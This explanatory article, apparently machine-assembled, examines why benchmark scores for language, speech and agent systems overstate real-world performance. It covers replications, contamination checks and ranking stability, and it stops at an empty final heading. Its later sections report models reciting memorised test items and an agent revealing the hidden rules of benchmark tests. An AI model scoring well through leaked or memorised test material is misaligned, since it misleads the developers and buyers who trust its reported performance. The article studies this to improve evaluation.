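# The Gap Between Benchmark Scores and Real-World Performance in Language Systems, and the Remedies Tried

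## What a benchmark score says and why real use can differ from it

Language systems are computer programs that take in or produce human language. They include classifiers that sort texts into categories, systems for question answering, speech recognition and translation, and the large language models behind today's chatbots and agents (an agent carries out a task in several steps, often by operating other software). Developers and buyers compare these systems mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Systems often perform worse in deployment, when real users use them for their own purposes, than their benchmark scores suggest.

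### Items, reference answers and a hidden test set

A benchmark usually has a test dataset and a metric, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre. Each item in the dataset pairs an input with a desired output, called the reference answer. The metric, or scoring rule, turns the system's outputs into a number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds the phenomenon, which is what the number is supposed to stand for. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the reference answer.

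The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, illustrates the labour involved in building a benchmark. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, rebuilt it using a nearly identical procedure. They sampled Wikipedia articles, split them into paragraphs and paid online workers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and mark the answers in the text. At least two other workers then answered each question, so every question had several reference answers.

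The test set of the original SQuAD is not public, so developers upload their system and it runs on questions they have never seen. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) explain why in *Language Models* by comparing the system to a student who gets the final exam a few weeks early. Whatever the student's intentions, the instructor can no longer tell from a high mark whether the student learned the material. Test data must be new to the system for the same reason, and researchers call data kept back this way "held out".

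### Three common scoring rules

Accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right. A classifier that labels eight of ten film reviews correctly has an accuracy of 80%.

F1 gives credit for partly correct answers. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the system produced. If the reference is "Robert F. Kennedy" and the system answers "Robert Kennedy", precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/3. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.8, whereas an exact-match rule would give this answer zero. For a classifier, the same formula counts whole items instead of words. A spam filter's precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, and its recall is the share of all spam that it flags.

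Pass rate is the share of tasks on which a system's work passes every check. Shu, Das and colleagues (2024) score conversations with agents this way in *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a report from Amazon's cloud business AWS. If an agent books the flight and hotel but never tells the customer the total cost, the whole conversation fails. If 27 of 30 conversations pass all their checks, the pass rate is 90%.

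Differences between such scores can be stated in percentage points or as relative percentages, and the two are easy to confuse. An increase in accuracy from 80% to 84% is four percentage points, or 5% in relative terms.

### The claim that a score supports

An accuracy of 90% supports the claim that the system would get about 90% of further items right if they came from the same source and were scored by the same rule. People usually want to conclude more. Kearns (2025) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care more about whether a system can do the mathematics in their tax return than about how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. That further conclusion needs its own evidence. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) follows the educational-testing tradition in treating validity as a property of the inferences people draw from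 a score, so the same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another.

Even a narrow claim based on a benchmark score needs a margin of error. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Splitting a difference into three parts

Suppose a system does well on its benchmark and worse on a new set of inputs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split such a difference into three parts, and Miller and colleagues applied the same split to question answering:

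L_S − L_S' = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D') + (L_D' − L_S')

L stands for loss, which in the simplest case is the error rate, so an accuracy of 90% is a loss of 10%. S is the original test set and S' is the new one. D is the distribution S was drawn from, meaning all the items the same procedure could have produced and the probability of each. D' is the corresponding distribution for S'. The numbers in the last column are invented.

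| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| L_S | error rate on the original test set | 10% |
| L_D | error rate to expect on fresh items from the original source | 12% |
| L_D' | error rate to expect on fresh items from the new source | 21% |
| L_S' | error rate on the new test set | 20% |

The three brackets come to −2, −9 and +1 percentage points. They add up to −10, the difference between the two error rates a tester would see, 10% and 20%. The minus sign means the system did worse on the new set.

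The first bracket, which Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap, comes from reusing the test set. Developers who try many versions of a system and keep the highest-scoring one end up with a system that suits those particular items. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, is the extreme case. In the example, it makes the system look two points better than it is.

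The second bracket is the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the kind of inputs a system was trained or tested on and the kind it receives later. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a program that judges whether reviews are favourable. "Runs for a long time" is doubtful praise for a film but high praise for a battery-operated toothbrush, so a program that does well on film reviews may misread reviews of electronics. In the invented case, distribution shift accounts for nine of the ten points.

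The last bracket is sampling error. The new test set is a finite sample, and here it happened to contain slightly easy items. The error shrinks as the sample grows. With the 10,000 images in one of Recht and colleagues' new test sets, the 95% confidence interval was at most one percentage point either way. With 100 items and an accuracy near 80%, it is about eight points either way, so a small in-house test gives only a rough estimate of accuracy.

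A tester can measure only L_S and L_S'. The two middle quantities are expectations over items that nobody has collected, so a single system's results cannot separate the effect of reusing the test set from the effect of a change in the inputs. Recht and colleagues got around this problem by comparing many systems. They rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as faithfully as they could, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning against the old test sets, so they should have lost the most if reuse had been the cause, but they lost less than earlier ones. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set.

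Recht and colleagues concluded that the drops came mainly from a change in distribution. They also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. The new images came from the same website and a similar period as the old ones, so small choices in selecting and cleaning the data were probably enough to move accuracy by more than ten points. Inputs from real users will normally differ from a benchmark far more than the new images differed from the old ones.

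### Two differences that the formula leaves out

The formula applies the same scoring rule on both sides, so it cannot measure any mismatch between that rule and what users accept. For example, the answer "Robert Kennedy" fails an exact match but would satisfy nearly anyone who asked the question. Conversely, a code change can pass every automatic test even though a project's maintainers would refuse it. Exact matching is still the usual choice. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used it and 40.7% used nothing else.

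A language model used as a judge can be stricter or more lenient than human annotators. Shu and colleagues had a model judge 90 conversations, then asked human annotators to judge the same ones without seeing the model's verdicts. The model passed 90% of the mortgage conversations, and the humans passed 97%. In software development, the model passed 77% and the humans 73%. Each field had only about thirty conversations, so the differences amount to one or two conversations, and the annotators were reading transcripts of other people's problems. The comparison can therefore show that model and human judgements differ, but it gives little indication of how much.

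The other omission is how people use the system. A test fixes the inputs in advance, but in a conversation, what the user types next depends on the system's last answer. Two systems serving the same people will therefore receive different inputs, and no single D' describes both. A person describing symptoms to a chatbot may also leave out the symptom that matters, which a written test case would have included.

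de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, identified five common ways in which benchmarks depart from real use: artificially generated language, tasks that nobody has outside the laboratory, test questions from people who are not prospective users, scripts that steer what those people write, and exchanges that end after a single turn. One of their examples is a benchmark of questions about photographs, which was partly inspired by the needs of blind people. Its questions came from sighted workers, whose instructions were to "stump this smart robot". A blind person trying to read a label has no such aim.

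Two concepts from psychology apply to benchmark scores. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. Ecological validity is the degree to which test findings carry over to naturally occurring situations.

Benchmarks can fall short on both counts. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. On BBQ, a set of questions meant to detect social bias, the models' accuracy ranking was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. This correlation is a reason to doubt that a high BBQ score means low bias, though it cannot establish what BBQ measures. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. As for ecological validity, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that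 Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

### Where the "37% gap" comes from

The difference is often put at 37%. AI Accelerator Institute, a trade website, reports that research from late 2025 "found a 37% gap" between benchmark scores and real-world deployment for business agents. Kili Technology, which sells data labelling, repeats the figure as a research finding. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* adds that the research drew on "production performance data from AWS and other enterprise deployments".

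Later writers cite Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, for a 37% gap between laboratory and production, but that paper did not measure one. Mehta mentions the figure in passing and cites an AWS report for it. The reference list credits that report to the wrong people, but the title is that of the report by Shu and colleagues, which found a difference of 37 percentage points between two laboratory set-ups. On 30 software-development scenarios, a team of agents had a pass rate of 90% and a single agent had 53%. One language model played the user, another simulated the results of the agents' tool calls, and a third judged the outcome. Neither set-up was used in production. The claim of a gap between laboratory and production seems to come from a misreading of this comparison.

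Mehta tested six agents on 300 business tasks. Their success rates were close, from 68.7% to 74.1%, but their cost ranged from $0.27 to $5.12 a task. Mehta also ran 60 of the tasks ten times each and reported how often an agent succeeded eight times in a row, with results from 52.1% to 72.8%. The best agent's score for eight successes in a row is higher than its score for a single attempt (70.3%). That is impossible on the same tasks, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

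Fifteen people who manage AI deployments rated the agents' results for readiness. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with success rate alone and at 0.83 with a composite that also counted cost, speed, reliability and compliance with rules. These ratings are expert opinion about test results, and no agent went into production, although the paper's summary calls this predicting "production success".

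Even a properly measured 37 would not describe the gap in general. It would need a unit, since a fall from 90% to 53% is 37 percentage points but 41% in relative terms. It would also need a task, since Shu and colleagues' comparison gave 37 points in software development, 30 in travel planning and 10 in mortgage questions, all with the same underlying model. The source of the inputs matters just as much. When Miller and colleagues varied only the kind of text that questions were about, the average loss was 3.8 F1 points on newspaper articles and 17.4 on product reviews.

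The size of the gap also depends on how much error users can tolerate and how much checking they can afford. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a procedure for businesses in which the buyer first sets the reliability the work requires. The evaluator then finds the cheapest arrangement of human checking that reaches it and confirms the choice on held-out cases. In a case study on clinical audits, with 16 agent systems and 750 cases, two systems were only 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy when they worked alone, but they differed once the evaluation included reliability and the human checking needed to reach it.

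## Measuring the difference on real users' inputs

Researchers can directly measure how much worse a system does in deployment by scoring it on inputs from the people who will use it and comparing the result with its benchmark score. The comparison is informative only if the inputs are the main thing that changed, so most of the procedure is meant to keep everything else the same.

1. Collect fresh inputs from the intended source. For a chatbot already in service, these are messages that users sent. Taking every message from a fixed period, or a random sample of them, avoids ending up with a collection of oddities. The inputs should be newer than the system's training data where possible.
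2. Label and score them by the benchmark's rules. Annotators need the same instructions, and each item needs about as many reference answers as before. SQuAD's F1 rule counts the best match with any reference answer, so extra reference answers raise the score.
3. Run the same systems, in the same versions and with the same settings, on both sets.
4. Ask people to answer a sample from both sets under the same scoring. If this human baseline falls as far as the systems do, the new items are probably harder for everyone or their labels are less reliable.
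5. Report the difference between each system's two scores, with a margin of error.

Suppose a system gets 90% of 1,000 benchmark items right and 78% of 400 fresh inputs. The standard error of a proportion p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.9 percentage points for the benchmark and 2.1 for the fresh inputs. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.3 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval, so the estimated drop is 12 points, plus or minus 4.5.

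When two systems have answered the same items, the tester should compare them item by item, because a hard batch lowers both scores and its effect mostly cancels out of the difference. Messages from the same person resemble each other, so 400 messages from 20 users carry less information than 400 messages from 400 users, and a calculation that ignores this gives too narrow a margin of error.

### The same questions about different text

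The SQuAD replication is a good example of the procedure because Miller and colleagues changed so little. They took paragraphs from Wikipedia, New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched paragraph lengths to the original dataset and gave workers the original interface, instructions, time limits and pay, adjusted for inflation. Then they ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard exactly as submitted.

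The researchers also set the human baseline themselves, because paid workers do not know how much detail a SQuAD answer should contain and get no feedback on their mistakes. They answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 training questions and comparing their answers with the reference answers.

| Source of the paragraphs | Questions | Average drop for systems (F1 points) | Drop for humans (F1 points) |
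|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The new Wikipedia set tests whether rebuilding the dataset made the questions harder. If it had, systems would have scored lower here too, but 95% of them scored within 2.7 points of their old result. Newer systems did not lose more than older ones, as Recht and colleagues had also found in image recognition, so heavy reuse of the test set had done little damage. However, three submissions scored unusually high on SQuAD's public development set, which their developers had used to train them.

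The human scores need the same check. People lost 2.7 points on new Wikipedia text, nearly as much as on Reddit and Amazon, so the switch to Reddit and Amazon text probably had almost no effect on their scores. Systems lost 12.5 points more on Reddit than on new Wikipedia text, and 15.9 more on Amazon reviews. Each human average is based on about 1,000 questions, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the difference between people's and systems' additional losses is far larger.

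To find out what made the new questions hard, Miller and colleagues sorted them by type of answer, by how far the question's grammar differed from that of the sentence containing the answer, and by the reasoning involved. They labelled the reasoning by hand for 192 questions per set. Matching the wording took some knowledge of the world in 8.3% of the original sample, 20.3% of the Reddit sample and 18.8% of the Amazon sample. If systems do worse on a category that becomes more common, their overall score should fall by a calculable amount. The calculated falls explained only a small fraction of the real ones, and virtually none for reasoning, so inspecting the questions would not have predicted the result on Amazon reviews.

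Averages also hide unexpected results from individual models. A standard version of BERT, a widely used language model of the time, lost about 2 points on New York Times articles and 12 on Amazon reviews. XLNet, which had matched the human score on the original test, lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 exact-match points on the New York Times articles, while a close variant did not show these drops.

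The best of the systems trained on six question-answering datasets scored higher on Reddit and Amazon text than any system trained on SQuAD alone. Many of the others gained little or nothing from the additional datasets, and all remained well below the human baseline.

These results cover systems from 2020 or earlier, and the questions still came from paid workers who had just read the paragraph. Real users usually have not seen the text that answers their question. The experiment isolates the effect of changing only the source text, and cannot show how much real users' questions would add to that effect.

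### First messages to three live chatbots

*HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) tested intent detection systems on messages from real customers. The researchers work for Haptik, a chatbot company whose own product was among the systems tested. In intent detection, a classifier assigns each message to one of a fixed list of purposes, such as asking about discounts or asking for a human agent. The chatbots served a mattress shop, a seller of fitness supplements and an online gaming site. The test sets contain the first messages that users sent over 15 days, with their slang, spelling mistakes and mixed languages. Company experts wrote the training examples after studying past messages, and tried to sound like customers.

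The systems were four commercial or open platforms (Dialogflow, LUIS, Rasa and Haptik) and a classifier built on BERT. A message is "in scope" if it fits one of the purposes on the list.

| Chatbot | Purposes | Training examples | In-scope test messages | Best in-scope accuracy | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattresses | 21 | 328 | 231 | 73.5% (BERT) | 75.8% |
| Supplements | 28 | 600 | 452 | 84.0% (Rasa) | 80.0% |
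| Gaming | 59 | 471 | 275 | 66.5% (Haptik) | 73.4% |

Arora and colleagues compared these results with the accuracies of over 90% that other researchers had reported on crowdsourced datasets, and concluded that there was a significant gap between crowdsourced tests and the real world. The difference is large, but the use of real users' inputs is only one possible reason for it.

The training sets were small. The gaming chatbot had about eight examples for each purpose, whereas the crowdsourced datasets have relatively large and well-balanced training sets. When Arora and colleagues removed training examples that meant nearly the same as others, the mattress set shrank from 328 examples to 180, and BERT's accuracy on mattress messages fell from 73.5% to 57.1%. They took this as a sign that the systems were not capturing meaning, since a system that understood one wording should not need the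 other. The fall also shows that accuracy depended heavily on the number of examples, so more training data might have closed part of the gap without any change in the test messages. A similar cut to the supplements chatbot's training set lowered BERT's accuracy by only 1.3 points.

The labels are also a problem. Annotators agreed on only 73 to 80% of messages, largely because the purposes overlapped, and experts settled the disagreements. Nobody measured how well a person would score against the final labels, but a system that scores 73.5% may not be far behind a person. Ranking the chatbots by annotator agreement gives the same order as ranking them by best accuracy. The mattress result also rests on only 231 messages, so its margin of error is almost six points either way.

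HINT3 shows that these systems did badly on these messages, but not how much of the shortfall came from the messages being real. Measuring that would require running the same trained classifiers on a crowdsourced test set for the same 21 mattress purposes and comparing the results. HINT3 does not include such a set.

Its results on out-of-scope messages do not depend on a comparison with other datasets. About 60% of the test messages (1,413 of 2,371) asked for something outside the chatbot's list, and in the gaming chatbot the share was 72%. The accuracies in the table exclude these messages.

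A classifier can decline to answer when its estimated probability falls below a threshold. The table uses a threshold of 0.1, at which systems hardly ever decline. Raising the threshold catches more out-of-scope messages but also rejects some that the system would have classified correctly. On the mattress messages, every system except LUIS assigned high confidence to a significant share of the out-of-scope messages, and LUIS avoided this only by losing in-scope accuracy. One customer asked, "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?" All four platforms classified this as a request to check a postcode. Even with the most favourable threshold, the best accuracy on any of the chatbots was in the low 70s for in-scope and out-of-scope messages combined.

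### Read speech and everyday speech

For speech recognition, the usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of words the system replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number of words in the human transcript. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from police body cameras. With 84 replacements, 46 omissions and 27 additions against a transcript of 484 words, the rate is 157/484, or 32.4%. The rate can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words.

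Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 snippets from each group by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The difference was wider among the worst transcripts, with error rates above 50% for 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers' snippets.

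Koenecke and colleagues attributed the gap to the acoustic models, the components that turn sound into candidate words, because it was equally large when both groups said identical phrases. Word choice did not explain it. At least 98% of the words each group used were in the recognisers' vocabularies, and three public language models predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better than the other group's.

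The two groups came from different interview collections, so differences in recording could have contributed to the gap in error rates. Results from Rochester, New York, suggest that this was not the main cause. Black speakers there were in the same collection as those in Princeville, North Carolina, but their median error rate was 20%, compared with 38% in Princeville. The Rochester rate was close to that of the white speakers in Sacramento. Features of African American English were about four times as frequent in the Princeville snippets as in the Rochester ones. However, only 13 of the speakers came from Rochester.

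Newer recognisers are larger and better, but they have not reliably closed this gap. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, cite a comparison by Metzger and colleagues of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. Across eight datasets, the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. Mojarad and Tang also ran their own tests on 10,036 utterances, examining two features of African American English: shortened word endings ("tes'" for "test") and the omission of "is" or "are" ("she happy"). Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors linked to each feature did not consistently decrease.

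In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) examined conversations between patients and nurses in home care. Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

A broader comparison of benchmark and everyday speech comes from Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*. They tested seven recognisers, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o Transcribe and OpenAI's Whisper, on FLEURS, a common benchmark of people reading sentences aloud, and on recordings of spontaneous conversation. These are the average error rates, counted in characters instead of words for the three Asian languages:

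| Language | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Chinese | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| Japanese | 5.1% | 19.7% |
| Korean | 5.9% | 19.5% |

Human annotators had an average error rate of 4.7% on samples from the whole benchmark, which also includes children's speech, accents and deliberately degraded recordings, so most of the audio was probably intelligible. But Tay and colleagues give no separate human figure for the conversations, so 4.7% and 19.9% are only roughly comparable. The read and conversational recordings also come from different collections, and transcribers differ over whether to write down filler words. Such differences in transcription may account for part of the 16-point gap in English.

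The same study shows that convenient substitutes for real speech can be misleading. When Tay and colleagues inserted short stretches of noise between phrases, the average error rate in English rose from 4.1% to 6.7% on read speech, but from 19.9% to 87.6% on conversation. Testing only on read speech would have made the noise seem harmless. Synthetic voices were also a poor substitute, with Whisper's error rate at 3.7% on computer-generated children's speech and 21.7% on recordings of real children.

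Newer recognisers still have large failures of this kind, and some of them arise in the software around the model. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor and Bhatti (2026) tested eleven systems for live dictation. Zoom's recogniser and two from AssemblyAI left out 26 to 28% of whispered words, while seven others left out at most 3%. Qwen3-ASR left out 32% because of a speech detector that Mansoor and Bhatti had added in front of it, and a more relaxed detector setting reduced this to 6%. A similar detector raised Whisper's error rate on whispered speech from 10.1% to 51.4%. All the English dictation came from one speaker reading a script, so the percentages would vary with other voices. But the detector's effect is large enough that testers should measure the complete product with the settings users will have.

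*AfriVox-v2* (2026) compared speech that was mostly read aloud with spontaneous speech in African languages and found that the change in performance varied by language and by model. A likely reason is that some models had already been trained on similar conversations, so test inputs need to be newer than the training data.

### Whether rankings survive when scores fall

A buyer choosing between systems may only need to know which one is best, even if every published score is too high. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are good for this purpose. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that accuracies do not carry over even between similar datasets but rankings do "to a surprising degree", which makes the ranking of models a benchmark's main scientific product.

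Much of the evidence comes from image recognition. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) assembled a dataset of noisy web images that was as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. They trained the best-known model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch. Accuracy was lower than on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order.

The SQuAD replication found much the same for language. When Miller and colleagues plotted each system's original score against its score on each of four new test sets, the points lay close to a straight line, which accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in the new scores. The slope was 0.92 for new Wikipedia text, 1.02 for the New York Times, 1.19 for Reddit and 1.36 for Amazon reviews. A slope of 1.36 means that a system 10 points ahead on SQuAD tended to be 13.6 points ahead on Amazon reviews, so the better systems'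 scores also tended to drop less.

A close fit across a hundred systems is of limited help in choosing among the top five. The systems' scores ranged from below 80 F1 points to 95, and almost any test would separate the best from the worst. Near the top, XLNet ranked first on SQuAD but fifth on Amazon reviews.

Large language models pose a more serious problem, as Hardt acknowledges. The image models had trained on the same data, and most of the SQuAD systems had at least trained on the same questions. Developers of language models choose their own data, often in secret, so one model may have trained far more than another on the kind of question in a benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Unlike contamination, it does not require the model to have seen any test item. It is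 not cheating, but it can rank a weaker model above a stronger one.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) measured how consistently 24 benchmarks ranked 61 models. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, and ranges from −1 to 1. With the models as released, the average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of pairs, ignoring ties. Benchmarks on the same subject were hardly more consistent, with a tau of 0.55 between the two in mathematics.

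Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's training set before testing it. The average tau rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs of models, and tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for the two mathematics benchmarks with a method that needs no such training set.

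This supports Hardt's explanation, but the more stable ranking helps only companies that intend to train a model further on their own data, because those that will use a model without further training still need the unstable ranking. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

Changes in the inputs can change how systems rank, too. In Tay and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-Audio had the highest error rate of the seven recognisers on accented English, 6.8%. On regional Chinese accents it had the lowest, 7.5%, while the next best had 37.9%.

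Evidence is mixed on whether rankings of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings, hold when the inputs change. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) rewrote the inputs of existing tests and compared the new rankings with the old. The average tau was 0.555 in English and 0.761 on multilingual data. Rankings from repeated rewrites agreed with each other more than with the original ranking, so chance was not the main cause of the change. *SHELF* (2026), by contrast, ranked 24 embedding models on artificial library records and found broadly the same order on two collections of real ones.

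Some of the disagreement comes from relying on complete rankings, which are less stable than comparisons between pairs of models whose order is statistically firm. *Measured or Real?* (2026) examined both. Of 93 firm pairs on a science benchmark, only one reversed when the researchers reworded the prompts. Complete rankings of all 15 models held up in at most two of six trials with different wordings.

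A tester can check in advance how stable a ranking is by resampling the test set. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compared speech recognisers in 50 languages and redrew the test set 5,000 times. When only the speakers varied, 201 of 210 pairs of models kept their order in at least 97.5% of the draws. When the languages varied as well, 183 did. The pairs that fell below that threshold were never more than four places apart. A published ranking is therefore more useful to a buyer for drawing up a shortlist than for picking the winner, which requires a test on the buyer's own inputs.

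Even a stable ranking doesn't show whether the best system is good enough. In Koenecke and colleagues' tests, Microsoft's speech recogniser performed best overall and Apple's worst, and Microsoft's did better than Apple's for both white and Black speakers. A hospital that chose Microsoft's system because of its ranking would have got the best one tested, but the system would still have got about 15 words in every 100 wrong for white speakers and 27 for Black speakers.

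## Finding scores earned by memorised answers or shortcuts

Testing on fresh inputs can show that a system's score falls, but not why the original score was high. Two possible reasons are contamination, which lets the system memorise answers, and a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in one dataset without the ability the dataset is meant to test. They need different checks, because new items written by the old procedure expose memorised answers but repeat the same patterns, so a system that relies on a shortcut can do just as well on them.

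### How test items reach the training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, where many pages copy the questions and answers of public benchmarks. They commonly filter out training text that shares long word sequences with a benchmark. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this filtering misses a good deal of benchmark material, including paraphrased questions, fragments of solutions, discussions of benchmark items, and synthetic data derived from those items.

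Restricting access to a benchmark only partly prevents contamination. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), restricted items can still enter training data when developers merge data from many sources, train a model on another model's outputs, or continue training an old model on newer text.

A model does not necessarily benefit from every test item in its training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added test items to training data. In one experiment, researchers distinguished between a model memorising an item and using it to score higher, and found that larger models and more repetitions led to more use. A tester who finds a benchmark question in the training data therefore cannot tell from that alone how much it raised the model's score.

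### GSM1k, a freshly written parallel test

A more direct method is to rebuild the test and compare the scores. The SQuAD replication found almost no inflation this way. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the mathematics benchmark GSM8K with 1,205 new problems, which they called GSM1k.

Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones needing the same number of steps. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if their answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers then removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

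The comparison works only if GSM8K and the newer GSM1k are equally hard. In one check, 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group that also held four GSM8K problems. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In another, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

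The worst-affected models scored 8 percentage points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about equally well on both sets. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so its GSM8K score overstated a real ability.

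The leading models' scores did not drop, perhaps because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or perhaps because a model that can solve such problems gains little from having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

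Memorisation was probably not the only cause of the drops. Models usually assign a higher probability to text they have trained on, so the researchers compared each model's drop with the probability it gave to the GSM8K test items, and found a rank correlation of only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the items a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8K items, hardly dropped. Training on the test task, or reusing the test set to choose between versions of a model, can also inflate a score. A parallel test measures the combined inflation from all these causes.

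GSM1k was private at first, but the researchers promised to publish it by June 2025. A published parallel test can leak like any other, so testers need to keep writing new ones.

### Models that can recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of memorisation. The researchers tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other items from the same test set. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched, and none of it had been in the input.

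| Base model | HumanEval items leaked (programming) | GSM8K items leaked | OpenBookQA items leaked (science) | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

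Such matches are hard to explain unless the models had seen the test. ERNIE and MiMo reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from one HumanEval problem. But the last column underrates any model that could have solved some of the leaked items unaided. ERNIE falls from first place to last in that column, but its true position is uncertain.

A model that reproduces none of the test may still have trained on it, because the method detects only text that the model writes out. Matches can also occur without memorisation. The benchmark WinoGrande consists of sentence pairs that differ by one word, so a model that has seen one sentence can produce the other. All four models "leaked" 13 to 14% of it, but Qin and colleagues do not count this as evidence that they trained on the benchmark.

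The researchers also looked for leaks in finished agents, using Terminal-Bench 4.0, where hidden tests check the agent's work. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. In ordinary attempts at 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on nine, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. These rates are rough because another model judged what counted as a hidden rule and each agent had only one attempt per task.

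### What rewording can and cannot prove

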